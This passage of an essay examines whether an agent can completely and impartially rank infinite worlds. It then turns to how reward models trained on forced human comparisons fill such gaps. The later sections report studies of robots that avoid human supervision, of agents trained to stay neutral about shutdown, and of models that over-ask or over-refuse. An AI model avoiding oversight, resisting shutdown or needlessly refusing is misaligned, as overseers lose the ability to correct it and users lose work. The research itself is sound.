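1. Put two worlds in the same class if a rearrangement of finitely many people turns one into the other.
2. Rank one class at least as high as another if some world in the first gives everyone at least as much as some world in the second. Different classes never tie at this stage. A finite rearrangement keeps the total of the people it moves, so it can't benefit someone without harming anyone.
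3. Use Szpilrajn's theorem to complete the ranking of classes without adding ties.
4. Rank every world as its class ranks.

When everyone has 0 or 1, the ranking in step 2 is the same as the sum preorder, which counts one world as at least as good as another exactly when finitely many people lose and at least as many gain. The finished ranking therefore completes the comparisons an impartial agent could already make. Conversely, any completion that keeps the sum preorder's ties satisfies Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity, so any limit on Svensson's rankings also applies to every such completion.

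### Almost every pair in strict order

Greinecker and Nielsen's ranking is a counterexample to Zame's claim, in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007), that these rankings would be of little use even if we had one, because they would have to tie almost all pairs of worlds.

"Almost all" here means with probability 1 when two worlds are chosen at random by tossing a fair coin for each person in each world, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. Greinecker and Nielsen's ranking ties the two worlds only if a finite rearrangement turns one into the other. Any particular rearrangement has zero chance of doing this, because infinitely many independent tosses would have to match. There are only as many finite rearrangements as whole numbers, so the chance that any of them works is also zero. The ranking therefore puts the two worlds in strict order with probability 1.

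By symmetry, the ranking should put the first world higher half the time, but the set of outcomes in which it does so is too irregular to have a probability. Mathematicians bound such a set from inside by the probability of the most probable ordinary set it contains, and from outside by that of the least probable ordinary set that covers it. A set is measurable if the two bounds agree. Zame correctly showed that "the first world ranks higher" and "the second world ranks higher" each have an inner bound of 0, but wrongly inferred that their union does too. Two sets can each contain no ordinary set of positive probability even when their union covers almost everything.

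Greinecker and Nielsen's correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* shows that in their example the inner bound is 0 and the outer bound is 1, as far apart as they can be. It also shows that Zame's other theorems still hold, because they use the faulty step only for sets that are assumed to be measurable.

### Why nobody can describe one

The most important of Zame's surviving theorems is that no complete, transitive ranking with Pareto and Finite Anonymity is measurable. For worlds in which everyone has 0 or 1, the argument becomes short if we borrow a step from a related proof by Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Social Welfare Relations and Irregular Sets*:

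1. Suppose the ranking is measurable, and choose worlds X and Y by coin tosses. Rearranging finitely many people in either world never changes whether X ranks above Y. The Hewitt–Savage law implies that such an event has probability 0 or 1.
2. By symmetry, "Y ranks above X" has the same probability. They can't both have probability 1, so both have probability 0, and X ties with Y with probability 1.
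3. Some fixed world Y therefore ties with almost every random X. Now change person 0's welfare in X from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The new world is just as random, so it almost certainly ties with Y as well.
4. X then ties with a world that differs from it only in person 0's welfare, which contradicts Strong Pareto.

Proving that a non-measurable set exists requires some form of the axiom of choice. In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The full axiom of choice fails in that model, but a weaker version called dependent choice holds. It allows an endless sequence of choices in which each may depend on earlier ones. Zame notes that dependent choice is enough for almost all of formal economics and classical analysis, but it isn't enough to prove that Svensson's rankings exist. Zame also shows that, even with the full axiom of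 choice, the standard axioms of set theory are consistent with there being no formula that defines such a ranking. So nobody can write down a formula and prove from those axioms that it defines one.

Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reaches a similar conclusion using a construction that happens to produce E, O and E−. The construction starts by marking infinitely many people on the list. The marks divide the list into blocks, each running from one marked person up to the next. The construction then compares two worlds. In the odd-block world, everyone in the odd-numbered blocks has 1 and everyone else has 0. In the even-block world, everyone in the even-numbered blocks has 1 and everyone else has 0. The marks "favour the even blocks" if the ranking puts the even-block world above the odd-block world.

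If we mark everybody, the odd-block world is E and the even-block world is O.

- Suppose the ranking puts O above E, so the marks favour the even blocks. Remove the mark from person 0. The odd-block world is now O and the even-block world is E−. O is above E, which is above E−, so the marks no longer favour the even blocks.
- Suppose instead that E is at least as good as O. Remove the marks from persons 0, 3 and 4. The odd-block world is now O with person 3 lowered to 0. The even-block world is E after persons 0 and 3 have exchanged welfare, which is as good as E. The marks now favour the even blocks.

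Lauwers proves that we can reverse the answer in this way for any infinite set of marks by removing some and keeping infinitely many. The sets of marks that favour the even blocks therefore form a non-Ramsey collection, meaning that every infinite set of marks has one infinite subset inside the collection and another outside it. The name comes from Frank Ramsey's theorem that this can't happen with pairs. However we sort all pairs of whole numbers into two kinds, some infinite set of numbers contains pairs of only one kind. Adrian Mathias showed that Solovay's model contains no non-Ramsey collection, so this proof also needs more than dependent choice.

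Solovay's model assumes that set theory is consistent with an inaccessible cardinal, a very large kind of infinity. Dubey and Laguzzi remove the need for that assumption by showing that Svensson's rankings also produce sets without the Baire property, a topological counterpart of measurability. Saharon Shelah had already built a model with dependent choice and no such sets, without assuming an inaccessible cardinal. Dubey and Laguzzi also prove that complete rankings require strictly more of the axiom of choice than non-measurable or non-Ramsey sets do.

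### A complete ranking without a utility function

Even if the agent could acquire one of Svensson's rankings, it would not be the expected utility maximiser that Omohundro predicted, because no assignment of real numbers to worlds can represent such a ranking. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved this in 2003 for any ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity, even if each person's welfare can only be 0 or 1.

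Their argument starts by labelling each person with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using every fraction. For each real number r between 0 and 1, the low world gives welfare 1 to everyone with a label below r and 0 to everyone else. The high world is the same except that one more person has welfare 1. By Strong Pareto, the high world has greater utility, so there is an interval between the two utilities. For any larger number s, the low world gives welfare 1 to everyone who has it in the low world for r, and to infinitely many others. By Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity, it is therefore better than the high world for r, so the intervals for r and s don't overlap. But every interval contains a fraction, and there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so there can't be a separate interval for each real number.

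By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent with such a ranking must violate at least one of the four axioms. If it satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, it must violate continuity, the axiom for which Bales found no money pump. An agent might therefore rank every pair of worlds to avoid guaranteed losses and still have no utility function.

### What a program can and cannot do

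Suppose a program can look up any person's welfare in two worlds and must then report how the worlds rank. The pairs that lead to a given answer form a measurable set. So by Zame's theorem, no such program can rank every pair of worlds where each person's welfare is 0 or 1 and satisfy both Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity. A faster computer or a larger neural network would not help, because it would still run a finitely described procedure.

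This limits what a developer can install in advance, but it doesn't stop an agent from filling gaps in its ranking later. An agent only ever compares finitely many pairs, and filling one gap at a time needs no axiom of choice. It can settle each comparison when it arises, much as an unexpected offer can settle one in a chain of trades. If it makes each decision by the method described above, Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees that some complete ranking will always fit its decisions so far, so it can always settle the next comparison consistently.

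The method also works for an infinite list of worlds. Suppose the agent cares only about worlds that some computer program can describe. These worlds can be numbered, so we could list all the pairs and fill each gap in turn by ranking the lower-numbered world higher. This defines a complete ranking exactly, without the axiom of choice. But no program could always apply it, because Strong Pareto requires telling identical worlds apart from worlds that differ in one person's welfare, and no general method can tell whether two programs produce the same output forever.

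An agent that proceeds this way chooses arbitrarily both the order in which it considers the gaps and the direction in which it resolves each one.

### Explicit rules and what they give up

An agent that prefers a single explicit rule has to give up completeness, Strong Pareto or Finite Anonymity. The table shows how five rules treat worlds in which everyone has 0 or 1.

| Rule | Order of E, O and E− | Ranks every pair | Strong Pareto | Finite Anonymity |
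|---|---|---|---|---|
| First difference | E, O, E− | Yes | Yes | No |
| Discounting | E, O, E− | Yes | Yes | No |
| Catching-up | E, O, E− | No | Yes | Yes |
| Long-run average | All tied | No | No | Yes |
| Fewest at the bottom | All tied | Yes | No | Yes |

The first-difference rule is a special case of a ranking in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026). With only two welfare levels, the rule finds the first person on the list who fares differently in the two worlds and chooses the world where that person does better. E and O first differ at person 0, and O and E− first differ at person 1. A program could apply this rule to any two different worlds, but the rule gives absolute priority to people who come early in an arbitrary numbering. It ranks a world in which only person 0 has welfare 1 above a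 world in which everyone except person 0 has welfare 1.

Dubey and Laguzzi designed the ranking for more than two levels, where it also favours changes that help a worse-off person and harm someone who remains better off. It works if every set of possible levels has a lowest member. If levels can descend forever, a complete ranking that favours such changes and never counts a gain for everyone as a loss can exist only if a non-Ramsey collection exists. This holds even if the ranking doesn't satisfy Finite Anonymity.

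Discounting spreads the priority more evenly. Suppose each person's welfare counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous person's. The total is then about 5.26 for E, 4.74 for O and 4.26 for E−. A program can calculate these totals to any desired precision, because the people after the first hundred add less than 0.0003 in total. But if persons 0 and 1 swap numbers, persons 2 and 3 do the same, and so on, E and O swap places in the ranking.

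The agent also has to choose a discount factor. This choice doesn't affect the order of E, O and E−, because O's total is always the factor times E's, and E−'s total is the factor times O's. But it can change other rankings. For example, giving 1 to each of persons 1 and 2 is better than giving 1 to person 0 if the factor is 0.9, but worse if it is 0.5.

Discounting can reverse comparisons the agent has already made. The sum preorder puts a world in which only persons 20 and 21 have 1 above a world in which only person 0 does. With a discount factor of 0.9, persons 20 and 21 have a combined weight of about 0.23 and person 0 has a weight of 1, so discounting reverses the order. Discounting completes the bare Pareto ranking, but not the sum preorder. An agent that starts from the sum preorder would have to abandon some of its preferences to adopt discounting, which is more than the pressure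 to fill gaps requires.

### Counting in order without discounting

The catching-up rule gives everyone equal weight but still counts them in order. One world is at least as good as another if, from some point on, its running total never falls behind. E's lead over O is 1 after one person, 0 after two, 1 after three, and so on. E is never behind and is repeatedly ahead, so it ranks higher. O beats E− in the same way. A stricter version, the overtaking rule, requires the better world to stay ahead, so it doesn't rank E against O.

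Exchanging welfare among finitely many people doesn't change the running totals once all of them have been counted, so catching-up satisfies Finite Anonymity. It also satisfies Strong Pareto, so by the results of Zame and Lauwers it must leave some pairs of worlds unranked. One such pair comes from dividing the list into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 people and so on. The first world gives 1 to each person in the first, third, fifth and later odd-numbered blocks and 0 to everyone else, and the second world does the reverse. The first world's lead at the end of each block is 1, −1, 3, −5, 11 and so on. Each world repeatedly overtakes the other, so catching-up can't compare them.

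The ranking again depends on an arbitrary choice, the order of the list. Swapping neighbouring numbers reverses the ranking of E and O. If the list takes two even-numbered people for each odd-numbered one (0, 2, 1, 4, 6, 3 and so on), E's lead grows without limit.

A rule based on long-run averages ignores these small leads. Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, studies the average welfare of the first n people as n grows. This average approaches 1/2 for E, O and E−. Discounting gives the same limits as the factor approaches 1, if we rescale the totals so that a world in which everyone has 1 scores 1. With a factor of 0.9, E scores about 0.526 and O about 0.474. With 0.99, the scores are about 0.503 and 0.497.

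Averages give numerical scores and satisfy Finite Anonymity, but they violate Strong Pareto because E− ties with E. Curing any finite number of people does not change the average, so an agent following this rule would have no reason to cure the fifty patients. Nakamura accepts a much weaker condition, that a change is an improvement if it benefits everyone by at least some fixed amount, and gets a ranking that is complete and continuous on worlds that have an average.

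Some worlds have no limiting average. In the example with doubling blocks, the average keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3. Nakamura extends the rule to such worlds with Banach limits, which generalise the ordinary idea of a limit, but the averages alone don't determine which extension to use, so an agent would have to choose an extension as well as the order of the list. The order matters even for E and O. If the list has two even-numbered people for each odd-numbered one, E has an average of 2/3 and O an average of 1/3.

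### How much of Pareto an explicit rule can keep

Many conditions lie between Strong Pareto and Nakamura's condition, and economists have worked out where explicit rules stop being possible. In 2019 Petri gave an explicit numerical rule that satisfies Finite Anonymity and counts a change as an improvement if nobody loses and the share of gainers among the first n people eventually stays above some positive number as n grows. The rule requires a finite number of welfare levels. It counts E as improved if every odd-numbered person rises to 1, but it need not count a gain to one person as an improvement.

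A complete ranking that an agent could write down can't satisfy much stronger conditions. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, consider gains to people whose share of the first *n* people keeps rising to a positive level as *n* grows, but may fall back towards zero in between. They use blocks that end at the 1st, 2nd, 6th, 24th and 120th person and so on, so that later blocks are much larger than everything before them. Any complete ranking that satisfies Finite Anonymity and counts all such gains as improvements implies that a non-Ramsey collection exists, even with only two welfare levels.

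A weaker condition allows explicit rules for more kinds of welfare. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require a change to count as an improvement if nobody loses and all but finitely many people gain. They prove that a numerical rule can satisfy this condition and Finite Anonymity if and only if the possible welfare levels contain no copy of the integers, which is a series that goes on forever both upwards and downwards. Such a rule can therefore exist when welfare is measured in whole numbers from 0 upwards, but not on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, which contains such a series (for example, …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …). With a continuous scale, every complete ranking that satisfies the two conditions implies that a non-Ramsey collection exists.

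For whole numbers, their rule prefers the world with fewer people at the lowest level. If the two counts are equal and finite, it compares the next level, and so on. If both counts are infinite, the worlds tie. E, O and E− all have infinitely many people at 0, so they tie. Rearranging the list, even by moving infinitely many people, leaves a world equally good. But an agent that adopted this rule would be indifferent to any improvement, even to infinitely many people, that left infinitely many others at 0.

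The arbitrary part of the rule is the order in which it checks welfare levels. Starting with the lowest makes sense when the levels are whole numbers, but in more complicated cases Dubey and Laguzzi's construction takes the order from an arbitrary list of fractions.

### Infinite totals

A different approach gives worlds infinite totals that still register a gain to one person. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, does this with hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite and infinitely small ones. The total for a world is, in effect, its whole sequence of running totals:

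| People counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | … |
| O | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | … |
| E− | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | … |

E is always 1 ahead of E−. E is 1 ahead of O after an odd number of people and level with O after an even number. To compare E with O, we need to decide whether the odd or the even positions count.

An ultrafilter settles this for every set of positions by classifying each set as large or not large. For any set, either it or everything outside it is large, but not both. The overlap of two large sets is large, and so is any set that contains a large one. In the kind that Ord uses, a set that leaves out only finitely many positions is always large. Two sequences stand for the same hyperreal number if they agree on a large set. If the set of odd positions is large, E exceeds O by 1 and O ties with E−. If the set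 of even positions is large, E ties with O and O exceeds E− by 1.

With either choice, the ranking of worlds is complete and satisfies both Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity. Basu and Mitra's theorem doesn't rule it out because its totals aren't real numbers. Ord acknowledges that such values conflict with the usual continuity axiom. The results of Zame and Lauwers also still apply, so nobody can specify the whole ultrafilter. An agent that decided the odd positions count would then have to choose between positions 1, 5, 9, ... and positions 3, 7, 11, ..., and would face further choices like this without end.

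Ord describes three ways to deal with totals that depend on the ultrafilter. We could leave them undefined, commit to one ultrafilter, or, as Ord does, accept only the claims that are true on all of them. E's total then determinately exceeds E−'s by 1, and O determinately ties with one of them, but it is indeterminate which, so the theory leaves open how E compares with O. Ord counts one world as determinately better only if its total is higher on every ultrafilter, which gives the same ranking as the overtaking rule. Ord describes the choice as one between incomplete rankings and ones that are "ineffable and arbitrary".

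Ord also suggests averaging over all ultrafilters, since intuitively half of them would make the odd positions large. E would then exceed O by 1/2, and O would exceed E− by 1/2. Discounting also suggests these values, because the differences between the discounted totals approach 1/2 as the discount factor approaches 1. Ord concedes that a suitable average is hard to define, and even a successful definition would start from one particular list of people.

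An agent could instead try to choose an ultrafilter on principle. Lauwers shows how to choose one that leaves a world equally good whenever people exchange welfare within consecutive blocks of a fixed length. With blocks of two, these exchanges turn E into O, so the two worlds are equally good, which seems fairer than favouring either. But O still ranks above E−, although exchanging persons 1 and 2, persons 3 and 4, and so on turns one into the other. The impossibility proof used both exchanges, and this ultrafilter respects only the one whose blocks start at person 0, so the agent has still chosen where the first block begins.

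People in an infinite universe aren't already numbered, and Ord sees no way to apply the method to a set of people with no added structure. For infinite space, Ord instead adds up welfare within a growing region, as expansionists do. Ord's version needs a single origin, but Ord notes that physical space seems to have no privileged one. Suppose person 0, person 1 and the rest live one kilometre apart along a road that is endless in one direction, and we compare the totals within 1 km, 2 km, 3 km and so on. From person 0's house, E is ahead of O by 1 at every even distance and level at every odd one. From person 1's house, E is ahead by 1 at every odd distance and level at every even one. With the same ultrafilter, moving the origin by one kilometre therefore changes whether E beats O or ties with it.

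## Training a model on forced comparisons

An AI system can acquire a complete ranking without anyone choosing a discount factor or an ultrafilter. Developers commonly train language models on comparisons in which people must pick one of two answers, so people cannot record that they are unable to compare the two. Training can also fill such gaps in a short-sighted agent's ranking through the offers the agent meets, but forced comparisons remove them earlier, when annotators fill in the form.

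### From a forced choice to a score

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a human annotator marks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what annotators will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The annotator generally cannot reply that the two answers are incomparable.

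Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) also uses it to study language models' own preferences. Each answer gets a score, and if two answers score a and b, the formula predicts that an annotator will pick the first with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). An answer's predicted chance of being picked is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by 1, and 88% if it leads by 2. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. Because the scores are ordinary numbers, any two answers are then either ranked or tied, even if nobody compared them.

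An invented example shows how this could extend to infinite worlds. Suppose annotators compare pairs of hospital reports on four patients, with 1 for each patient who recovered and 0 for each who did not. If one report has an extra recovery, nearly nine in ten annotators choose it. If each report has a single recovery, annotators have no reason to prefer either but must still choose. When one of the two recoveries is the first patient's, 55% pick that report; otherwise, they split evenly. A reward model can fit these choices by giving 2.2 points for the first patient's recovery and 2 points for any other patient's.

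Someone now asks the language model about E and O, and it describes E as "1, 0, 1, 0 and so on". If the reward model treats this as another hospital report and scores the first four entries, it ranks all four worlds:

| | E | O | E− | O− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List begins with persons 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| List begins with persons 1, 0, 3, 2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Annotators have no bias towards the first patient | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

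No annotator considered an infinite population, but training rewards the language model for choosing E over O, or O over E if the list starts with person 1. More careful annotators would not have prevented this. Without the annotators' slight bias, E and O would tie, but O would still rank above E−, which is impossible in an impartial ranking. The score also leaves out everyone after the fourth entry, so curing person 5 would not raise it.

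A real reward model is a neural network that takes the whole description as input, and its scores are hard to predict. But it has to give each world a number, and any numbers it gives these four worlds will violate Strong Pareto or Permutation Invariance. If the trained agent later protects its preferences, a preference it picked up by accident from the hospital data could become permanent.

### How a rational annotator comes to look irrational

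Benavoli and colleagues think forced choices also mislead an AI system about the people it learns from. They study an assistance game between a robot and a human. The robot's only aim is to satisfy the human's preferences, which it has to learn from her choices. When it considers a new act, it can carry it out, do nothing, or defer to the human, who may approve the act or switch the robot off.

Suppose first that the human has a single utility function. If she always chooses according to it, the robot never does better by avoiding her supervision. If she sometimes chooses by mistake, and the robot is certain what she wants, deferring to her is never its best option, because she might reject an act that would help her. In 1,000 simulated games, Benavoli and colleagues gave robots 30 noisy choices to learn from. The robots that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility never found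 it optimal to defer.

Suppose the human cares about two things, such as accuracy and kindness. One answer scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for kindness, and the other scores 1 and 3. She can't compare them, but the form requires a choice, so she weighs the two qualities somehow. If she gives accuracy a weight of 55% on Monday and 45% on Tuesday, she picks the first answer on Monday and the second on Tuesday. She scores accuracy and kindness the same way on both days, and on either day she would prefer an answer that was better on both.

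If a robot assumes that its supervisor has one utility function when she actually weighs options on two scales, her choices will look contradictory. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if her weights vary slightly around an average, her choices look approximately like those of someone with a single utility function who makes random errors. The apparent errors are largest where her two scales conflict. A robot that is certain about her utility function would then avoid her supervision, although she has done nothing irrational.

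The proposed remedy is to let the human say that she cannot compare two options, and have the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. If the human is rational, neither acting at once nor doing nothing is then better than deferring to her. In a small demonstration, this method recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 choices among 60 options.

Benavoli and colleagues call current alignment procedure "flawed from the start", which goes further than their theorems. A robot that learns from forced choices avoids supervision in every case only if it is also certain of what it has learned, and it may still defer if it allows for its own uncertainty. The remedy also does not help a robot that is certain about a human who makes real mistakes. Their argument is stronger as a complaint about lost information. When an impartial annotator splits her choices evenly between E and O,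 and between O and E−, fitting a single score means treating some of those choices as errors about an order she doesn't have.

### What tests of current models can detect

Researchers have run several tests of language models' preferences since late 2025. None of the five described here asked a model about an infinite world, and most could not have revealed a gap in its preferences.

In Buchanan and Foster (2026), *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, twelve models chose between investment portfolios with different returns and risks, and had to answer with a single letter. The study's "completeness" measure is only the probability that a model gives one of the letters on offer, so a model that had no preference and picked a letter at random would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B to 1.000 for several other models.

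In another test, Buchanan and Foster offered each model the same portfolio under both letters and scored its choices on a scale from 0 (always the same letter) to 1 (an even split). Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite all scored 0.000. Always choosing the same letter is harmless when the portfolios are identical, as Buchanan and Foster point out. But if a model like this had to choose between E and O and had no other basis for a choice, the order of the options in the prompt could determine its answer. A developer who used the model as an annotator would then train the next model on preferences that came from that order.

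Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested whether models make coherent trade-offs. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five scenarios, choosing 3 also brought a threat, such as deletion or reduced computing power, at one of eleven intensities. In the sixth, choosing 2 brought free time. The researchers ran each prompt 50 times at each intensity. Intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, but only five of the 48 (10.4%) met the study's standard for coherent preferences. The researchers found no trade-off in 26.

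These figures are weak evidence about completeness. A model that takes the three points whatever the threat shows no trade-off, but its preference is very clear. The models also had no option to reply that they couldn't compare the points with the threat.

Chawla and colleagues looked for structure in models' inconsistencies by having seven open-weight models choose repeatedly between jokes, between people in moral dilemmas, between cities by population and between isotopes by half-life. In the dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. They found that random noise around a single ordering could not explain such patterns, and that a mixture of several complete orderings often predicted new choices better. For the moral dilemmas, the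 effective number of orderings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

Forced choices can't show whether a model has such a mixture of orderings or a single ranking with gaps. For example, a model that draws one of two orderings with equal probability before each choice, either E, E−, O, O− or O, O−, E, E−, will split evenly between E and O, split evenly between O and E−, and always choose E over E−. A model with the impartial ranking that picked at random whenever it had no preference would produce the same data. Some mixtures may also have nothing to do with values. Chawla and colleagues found almost five orderings in OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, where each question has a right answer.

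Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, came closest to testing gaps. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. For example, ranking an apple above a banana, a banana above a cherry and a cherry above a date doesn't settle whether someone would prefer an apple and a date to a banana and a cherry. The models nearly always picked a bundle anyway. They chose the one with the best single item, even when it contained one item and the other contained twenty. Only a few responses described this rule as an assumption.

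The rule resembles the first-difference ranking of infinite worlds, which puts E above O because person 0 does better in E. When Hosseini and colleagues let the models write code, the models got every question about incomparable bundles wrong because they built the same assumption into their programs.

Some models made the opposite mistake to inventing an answer. When asked whether a list of stated comparisons implied that someone preferred one item to another, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B often declared the items incomparable even though a longer chain of comparisons connected them. Adding "there is not enough information to decide" as a possible answer helped Gemini recognise unsettled cases, but led Claude to choose that answer in settled cases too. All these questions concerned somebody else's preferences, and a model that fails to notice a gap in another person's ranking could still have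 gaps in its own.

The most recent test gives more favourable evidence that models can tell when preferences are unsettled. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as finding a flat for a group when one comparison in somebody's ranking was missing. If the same flat was best whichever way the comparison went, the model was supposed to choose it. If not, it was supposed to ask about the missing comparison. In other tasks no flat met the requirements, and the model was supposed to propose relaxing one. On 4,320 prompts, GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response 92.57% of the time. The tasks came in matched pairs, with one task in each pair requiring only action, and Astra got both right in 85.56% of pairs.

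Astra's errors were mostly unnecessary interventions. Of its 321 failures, 303 came in tasks where it should simply have acted, as did 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551. On another set of 540 pairs, specifying what the response had to contain raised Astra's success rate from 76.67% to 98.33%.

Li and colleagues tested missing information, where the model could learn the answer to each hidden comparison by asking. Someone who ranks infinite worlds impartially has no hidden answer about E and O. Still, the two studies suggest that models handle unsettled preferences better when the instructions explicitly let them ask, although the later study also used newer models.

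### Training a gap in on purpose

Thornley's proposal for agents that allow shutdown depends on training them to have no preference between courses of events of different lengths. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way.

The agents moved around a grid collecting coins, and could lengthen the game by stepping on a button. The training method gave them less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. Cullen and colleagues then measured the agents' neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when an agent chooses every available length equally often. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

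The even split reflects a gap rather than a tie, because neutral agents keep choosing evenly when the longer game offers more coins. Thorstad considers this a serious drawback. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long game offers 100. An ordinary agent lengthens the game every time and collects 100, while a neutral one averages 50.5. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because each collects every coin available in the time it has. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he goes to jail.

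Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure departs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. A defender of the proposal can add that the gap is meant to cause this loss, because an agent that wants a longer game to collect more coins also has a reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad answers that the leading arguments for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown need substantial extra assumptions, so it is unclear whether developers should accept the loss.

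The objection has less force for E and O. We can see from the number of coins that the neutral agent is losing something, but no impartial measure ranks E against O, so an agent that picks evenly between them loses nothing by any such measure. It could still miss improvements over a series of trades if it didn't plan ahead.

Knowing which gaps to train is harder. The length of a game sorts outcomes into classes, and the developer wants the model to have no preference between outcomes in different classes. Infinite worlds don't divide into such classes, so a developer would have to decide for each pair whether to train a gap. No program can decide this correctly for every pair of worlds that programs can describe, even with only two welfare levels.

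### Ways to leave the gap open

The simplest change is to add a "cannot compare" option to the annotator's form. Some annotators would probably use it to avoid difficult questions, much as Claude overused a similar option. The larger problem is that a reward model with a single score cannot represent that answer.

A developer might keep the single score and treat two options as incomparable when their scores are close. Benavoli and colleagues use this rule for people who have one utility function but can't detect small differences. With a threshold of 1, scores of 2 for E, 1 for O and 0 for E− give the right result, because only E and E− differ by more than 1. Adding O− makes the rule fail, whatever scores and threshold the developer chooses:

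1. E must beat E− by more than the threshold, and O must beat O− by more than the threshold. The combined scores of E and O therefore exceed those of E− and O− by more than twice the threshold.
2. E must not beat O− by more than the threshold, and O must not beat E− by more than the threshold. The same combined difference is therefore at most twice the threshold, which is a contradiction.

Using two utility functions can preserve the impartial ranking of these four worlds. One function ranks them E, E−, O, O− from best to worst, and the other ranks them O, O−, E, E−. The ranking is preserved if the agent prefers one world to another only when both functions rank it higher, so that each function can block a preference as members of the committee veto each other's trades.

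No list of such functions, even an infinite one, can cover every infinite world. Basu and Mitra's argument against a single utility function also applies to lists, because at least one function on the list would have to separate uncountably many of their pairs of worlds, which their argument shows is impossible. Training involves only finitely many descriptions of worlds, so this limit need not stop a developer from leaving particular pairs unranked. But learning even a few functions may be difficult. On artificial data, Chawla and colleagues' method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

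The developer must also decide how the agent uses its functions. Suppose it draws one at random for each trade. An agent that holds E may draw the second function and accept O, then draw the first and accept E−. A quarter of the time, the agent therefore ends up with a world that both functions rank below E. To avoid this, it would need to remember what it had turned down or commit to a plan for the whole series.

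The remaining option is to refer such choices to people. A sensible starting point is the rule in Li and colleagues' test, under which the agent acts if one option is best on every function and otherwise asks. This would keep the agent useful for ordinary tasks, provided that models learn to stop asking when they have enough information. Asking also has drawbacks. In Benavoli and colleagues' game, if messages carry a penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never defers, even to a rational human.

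Referring a choice to a person makes most sense when that person has information or authority the agent lacks. A patient can say which of two treatments she wants, and a government can decide which of two incomparable projects to fund. Neither can supply an impartial ranking of E and O, though they can still choose between the two. If the developer adds that choice to the training data as a comparison, the reward model will learn a ranking that the people who chose never endorsed. The developer should therefore record the choice as a one-time decision and leave it out of the reward model's training data.
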